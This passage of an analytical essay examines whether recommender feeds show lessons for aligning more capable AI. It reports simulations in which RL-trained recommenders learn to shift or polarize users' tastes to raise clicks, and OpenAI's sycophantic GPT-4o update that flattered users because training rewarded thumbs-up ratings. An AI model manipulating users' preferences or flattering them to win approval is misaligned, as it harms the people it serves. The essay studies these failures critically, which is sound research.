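Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the essay in its comments. He was unconvinced that recommenders had a major problem at all; Shah had also written elsewhere that people who study them in depth see different problems from the ones most people imagine. Vendrov conceded that the evidence of harm was weak, but argued that optimising for people's considered judgment would probably do a lot of good anyway. Shah replied with several ways in which it could go wrong:

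- A company can afford only some thousands of careful judgments. A model trained on so few might give high scores to terrible things it has never seen, such as posts encouraging suicide.
- The people who supply the judgments may not resemble other users. If they disapprove of mindless fun, the system will take it away from people who want it.
- People may judge badly on reflection. They might remove everything that seems unvirtuous, find the result dull and stop using the service.

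The survey evidence supports the first objection. Platforms can collect huge numbers of one-question surveys, yet one platform's predictions still had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the answers. Monthly reviews would be rarer and harder to trace to particular posts.

Another commenter suggested handing questions about ranking policy to mini-publics, which are small deliberating groups of citizens chosen to reflect the population. This is a good answer to the worry about unrepresentative judges. Shah agreed that it could help, but pointed out that a system would still have to predict what such a group would say about most posts. He also thought that a group keen to bridge divides might stop recommending news and politics, and so leave people ignorant.

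A commenter who works on Netflix's recommender raised a third objection, which is harder to settle. He asked what it would mean if recommendations based on stated preferences led more people to cancel. They might be better off without Netflix, or they might have been wrong about what they would enjoy. A trial would have to follow people after they left to find out which.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

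The largest test of alternative rankings by any of the paper's authors is Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Hadfield-Menell is also an author, and helped to judge the competition that selected three of the five ranking algorithms. The other two were the research team's choice. For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Each person got one of these rankings or, in the control group, the platform's own:

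| Ranking | Change to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raises posts and comments that show qualities such as curiosity and compassion |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, and lowers insults and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political and social posts with ones that both parties' supporters should value |
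| Add News | Inserts news from 95 credible sources of varied politics |

The main measure of polarization was how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than the other party, and how much more comfortable they were having friends in their own party. Averaged over the five rankings, polarization fell by 0.027 SD. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 points, roughly as much as it has widened every two and a half years in recent decades. Only Add News and the ranking that also lowered toxic posts had significant effects individually.

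Polarization was one of ten main outcomes, so a single significant result could be luck. But an earlier experiment on X had narrowed the same gap by 2.1 points, which makes luck less likely. The effect might also be larger if a platform adopted these rankings, since the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media on their phones. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although Stray, Baker and colleagues found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups.

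Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. The researchers don't know why X was different. The rise suggests that X's own ranking doesn't maximize the time users spend, and that at least one platform could reduce polarization without reducing the time users spend there.

Users' reports of good and bad experiences on the platforms worsened slightly, by 0.038 SD, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Their well-being didn't change. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray suggests that more news about the other side may be depressing. He adds that the team had no real chance to test the rankings on users and improve them first.

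The trial was much closer to values engineering than to the participation that the 2021 paper called for. Experts decided which qualities to promote, classifiers found them, and the people whose feeds changed had no say. Even Diverse Approval, which sounds like a vote, relied on a language model to guess what an average Republican and an average Democrat would find valuable, and the team didn't systematically check those guesses against real people. The trial is good evidence that a feed can serve a social goal slightly better with little loss of engagement, but it provides almost no evidence about whether users can choose the goal.

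### Do companies have reason to change?

Engagement ranking keeps people on a platform. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% and 10% respectively. Companies that depend on advertising won't readily accept losses of that size, so they are more likely to adopt remedies that add to engagement ranking than ones that replace it.

Some quality measures increase engagement only in the long run. Facebook removed many of its quality measures, such as penalties for clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than other users and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, viewing time also fell at first and rose later. Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after a test of one or two weeks, which would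 have been misleading in both cases.

These are only two cases, known from leaked documents and a YouTube executive's account. Companies have little reason to publicise improvements that lost them users. Staff at several platforms said that predicted answers to at least one of their surveys correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

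Retention gives companies a reason to remove clickbait, because it annoys the people who click on it. It gives them much less reason to reduce polarization, because the benefit goes largely to people other than the user, and the user may enjoy the feed a little less. Pressure to pursue goals like that has to come from elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues list advertisers, regulators, app stores and the press among the reasons platforms care about quality.

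Lawsuits add to the pressure by making internal research public. The figures on hidden like counts came out in a case that Massachusetts brought against Meta in 2023. The case also cited Meta's finding that young users rarely change their settings and feel overwhelmed when they try to adjust their notifications. Such evidence makes it harder for a company to defend its defaults by pointing out that users can change them.

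## What does the case show about aligning more capable AI?

Stray and colleagues applied ideas from AI alignment to recommenders. A method such as inverse reward design could improve a feed even if feeds had nothing in common with advanced AI. Others have treated recommenders as practice for aligning more capable AI, or as evidence of what could go wrong with it. That use needs more support, because it requires showing that recommenders and advanced AI fail for the same reasons.

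### Recommenders as practice

In their 2019 essay, Vendrov and Nixon argued that work on recommenders would help to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. They listed technical problems that the two have in common:

- Intelligence agencies and marketers constantly try to manipulate feeds and search results, and advanced AI will also have to withstand attack.
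- Both kinds of system need to learn what people value from ordinary language, which carries more information than clicks.
- Careful human feedback is scarce, so both need to make the most of a little.
- Both should be able to explain their choices and ask people what they meant.

Recommenders also have billions of users, so researchers could discard bad ideas faster than they can in toy environments. In their essay, Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1 to 10% of the AGI alignment problem, but they could imagine the true share being 0.1% or 90%. Vendrov had very low confidence in the essay's numbers.

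They also saw ways success could do harm. People who come to trust well-behaved feeds might hand more decisions to AI, even if the methods that worked for feeds fail in more capable systems. A company that can reduce anger in a feed could also use that ability to increase it. And a partly aligned feed that suppresses anger might hide news that should make people angry, such as the failure to prepare for Hurricane Katrina. A commenter added that an early fix that works only for recommenders could leave the industry with little interest in methods that would also work for advanced AI.

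In October 2021 they added a note calling the evidence of concrete harm from recommenders "quite weak and speculative", and said that their main argument did not depend on it. That is fair as far as using recommenders to practice alignment goes, since a system can be a good test bed without hurting anyone. The weak evidence is a bigger problem for people who cite recommenders as an example of misaligned AI already doing damage.

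Shah, who had prompted the note, thought that people who want to make AGI safe should work on that directly. He also thought the problems were fundamentally different, because alignment researchers worry about systems that deliberately plan in new situations, and recommenders don't do this. Vendrov called this the real crux. He replied that a small but growing share of recommenders could carry out new and complex sequences of actions, because companies trained them with reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximize reward over time. Shah asked how he knew, since most such systems seemed to repeat whatever had worked before. Neither offered evidence from a deployed recommender.

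Shah's advice looks stronger now than when he gave it. Chatbots give researchers plenty of feedback from ordinary users, and they resemble the AI he worries about much more than recommender feeds do.

The commenter from Netflix asked how anyone would measure a recommender's alignment. He was certain that people preferred Netflix's recommendations to random ones, so in that basic sense the recommendations were already aligned. Another commenter suggested a slightly stricter standard, that users should be better off because the recommender exists, and mentioned trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations.

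The Netflix employee's question weakens the argument for practising on recommenders because they give fast feedback. Ranking changes seldom have a detectable effect on well-being, so researchers would get fast answers mainly about engagement.

### Can a feed change its users?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses recommenders as a warning. In a passage from his book *Human Compatible*, quoted in the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users’ preferences?*, he writes that an algorithm can get more clicks by changing people than by finding what they already like. He argues that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so an algorithm that maximises clicks learns to make its users more extreme. He counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

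Making users more predictable can only raise a recommender's reward if training rewards a recommendation for clicks that come later. X's formula scores a post on the reactions it will probably get now, so a post doesn't score higher for making its reader more predictable next month. Reinforcement learning can reward later clicks, and Facebook has at least experimented with it for notifications.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that offers each reader 30 political articles, one at a time. A strongly left-wing reader starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Articles from the opposing side make readers keener on their own side, up to a 75% chance of a click. Suppose that ten right-wing articles are enough to reach that limit:

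| Plan | Expected clicks |
|---|---|
| 30 left-wing articles | 30 × 0.4 = 12 |
| 10 right-wing articles, then 20 left-wing ones | 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.75 = 16 |

A recommender that optimizes only for the next click would never choose the second plan, but the one that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained on total clicks learned a very similar one. With left-wing readers, it spent about a quarter of the session inferring their views and the next quarter showing mostly right-wing articles, then went back to articles they agreed with.

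The researchers built the polarizing effect into the simulation, so the result shows that software can learn to exploit such an effect if one exists. The effect may not exist in this form outside the simulation. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, adding news from politically varied sources reduced polarization, although credible news probably provokes people less than partisan posts do.

Russell and Hadfield-Menell both worked on a second simulation, which Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, built around users whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect the feed to offer. Users with certain tastes also choose more predictably, which makes them more profitable to serve. The researchers scored each recommender by its users' tastes at the time, which gives engagement, and then scored the same items by the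 tastes users had started with:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting users' tastes to a point where the items it recommended had no value by their original tastes. The short-term recommender shifted them in the same direction, but less, so a company can't avoid the problem just by optimizing for the short term. The penalty worked well but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would increase engagement, and wrote that nobody had yet measured how much of it happens in practice.

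Experiments on real platforms show that feeds can change people, though not yet in the way Russell describes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. Turning it off for those already using it had no comparable effect, probably in part because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it. This may help explain why an earlier trial that switched off Meta's algorithms found no political effects.

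However, polarization and partisanship didn't change significantly, and predictability was not among the outcomes measured. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes another lasting change, which began with a platform's temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign first changed what users did, the recommender then learned from their new behaviour, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended.

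Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a good test of Russell's claim. A recommender exploits its influence over users only if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations couldn't change anyone's tastes. X's algorithm may promote conservative posts because they get reactions today. If so, it would promote them even if tastes were fixed, and the change in opinions is a side effect. Neither field experiment makes this comparison. Russell's mechanism is plausible for recommenders that train on long-term rewards, but there is no good evidence that it operates in a real one. His claim about fascism goes far beyond what anyone has shown.

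The simulations are still a warning for other AI. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) points out that a system can have an incentive to change its users but not act on it until engineers change how they train it. A company that switched from predicting the next click to reinforcement learning could end up with a system that manipulates users, even if the stated goal stayed the same.

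### Objectives, incentives or evidence?

The lessons for other AI depend on why feeds fail. The most obvious possible cause is the objective that engineers give the software. If that is the main cause, companies need better objectives, and research on how to specify them should also apply to other AI. YouTube's moves from clicks to watch time and then to surveys fit this view.

Facebook put protecting its "meaningful social interactions" metric ahead of fixing the metric's side effects. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that an AI system can do exactly what its operator intends and still do harm, because the operator's goals conflict with other people's. They describe how a user's desire for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric in the recommender, daily active users in the company and quarterly revenue in the market. On this account, developers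 could learn to make AI do exactly what they intend and still leave the public no better off.

Vendrov co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*, but its emphasis differs from that of his 2019 essay. In the essay, he expected companies to adopt aligned recommenders once research had shown them to be practical and profitable. The paper puts distorted incentives first among its reasons why alignment has proved difficult, and calls for institutions to change along with the technology.

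Competition might correct some of those incentives. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) uses a toy model of 1,000 users who either cooperate with or cheat their neighbours in a network. Users who want to replace a cheating neighbour ask a recommender for a new one, and these requests count as engagement. An aligned recommender introduces users to cooperators, but introducing them to cheats produces more engagement because those users come back with repeat requests.

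When everyone used the engagement recommender, 6% of users ended up cooperating, compared with 52% under the aligned one. Carvalho then let users copy better-off neighbours' choice of recommender. The aligned recommender started with 10% of users and spread to more than half, and cooperation reached 47%.

This is encouraging, but the model makes competition easy. Its users can see who is better off, and they keep their contacts when they switch. People who leave a real social network usually lose contacts, and they can't easily tell whether a rival would be better for them. The "engagement" recommender in these contests was also a stand-in that suggested people at random. Carvalho warns that a recommender trained to compete might treat users well until it dominated and then exploit them. Judging by this model, competition between AI systems will help most where people can tell what a system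 does for them and can easily leave it.

If the fault lies in inferring what people want from what they do, neither better incentives nor competition would fix it. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a platform run only to make its users happy can still fail them this way. On X, for example, people reply to posts that annoy them, and the algorithm counts those replies as interest. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study of 715 X users, which found that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's stated values than posts that matched them.

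Edelman and colleagues think much of AI training shares this fault. They group engagement ranking with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots in which people choose between answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Both methods record what someone chose but not why, so a considered value looks the same as an impulse or a response to social pressure. The researchers want AI to use "thick" models of value, which also represent why people care about something. In one existing method, a language model interviews people about a hard case, such as what ChatGPT should tell a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It records what they think deserves attention in the reply, such as kindness, and filters out slogans.

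Proponents of these models concede that the models are still mostly theoretical. They also say the approach constrains only the form of values and leaves the content to each person. That is hard to maintain completely, because one version would exclude "acquiring wealth" as a mere means to other things, and some people would disagree.

### Chatbots and approval

The closest parallel to engagement ranking so far comes from ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

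OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This seemed reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said that its changes had weakened the main reward signal. Some testers had found the model slightly "off". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well in A/B tests, which compare a new version with the old one.

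Much of this resembles what happened at YouTube and Facebook. OpenAI used an immediate reaction, the thumbs-up, as a proxy for benefit, but people give a thumbs-up to answers that merely please them as well as to answers that help them. A test that measured the same kind of reaction couldn't reveal the problem.

A thumbs-up is a stated preference, since the user is explicitly judging the answer. Stray and colleagues hoped that asking people what they value would correct the errors of inferring it from their behavior. The GPT-4o episode suggests that asking isn't enough if it's done too early. Someone who has just read encouraging advice about quitting a job can say whether she liked the advice, but she won't know for months whether it was good. This is a reason to prefer later judgments, even though they are difficult to collect.

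The episode is weaker evidence about incentives. OpenAI blamed its training and testing and withdrew a version that had done well with users, whereas Facebook protected its metric. But that explanation is OpenAI's own, and the company acted after users had complained in public. Obvious flattery is easy to complain about, so a milder version might have kept its good ratings and stayed in use.

A chatbot can also write flattery to suit one person, whereas a recommender can only pick from what people have already posted. On the other hand, OpenAI could undo the damage to its model by restoring an earlier version, while Facebook could not so easily undo what publishers and political parties had learned from its ranking about how to write.

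Shah's distinction applies here too. GPT-4o appears to have flattered people because training had rewarded flattery, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model planned to win them over. Feeds and flattering chatbots are good evidence that training on a poor proxy produces behaviour nobody asked for. They provide little evidence about whether a more capable system would make its own plans or resist correction, since neither X's formula nor GPT-4o did anything to stop engineers from changing it.

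OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should make empty flattery less rewarding, but it could also create the incentive that Carroll and colleagues simulated. A chatbot trained on satisfaction over months can score well by helping people or by gradually making them easier to satisfy. Ratings alone may not distinguish the two because, as Edelman and colleagues point out, after a long conversation it is hard to separate what a user wanted from what the model suggested and the user accepted.
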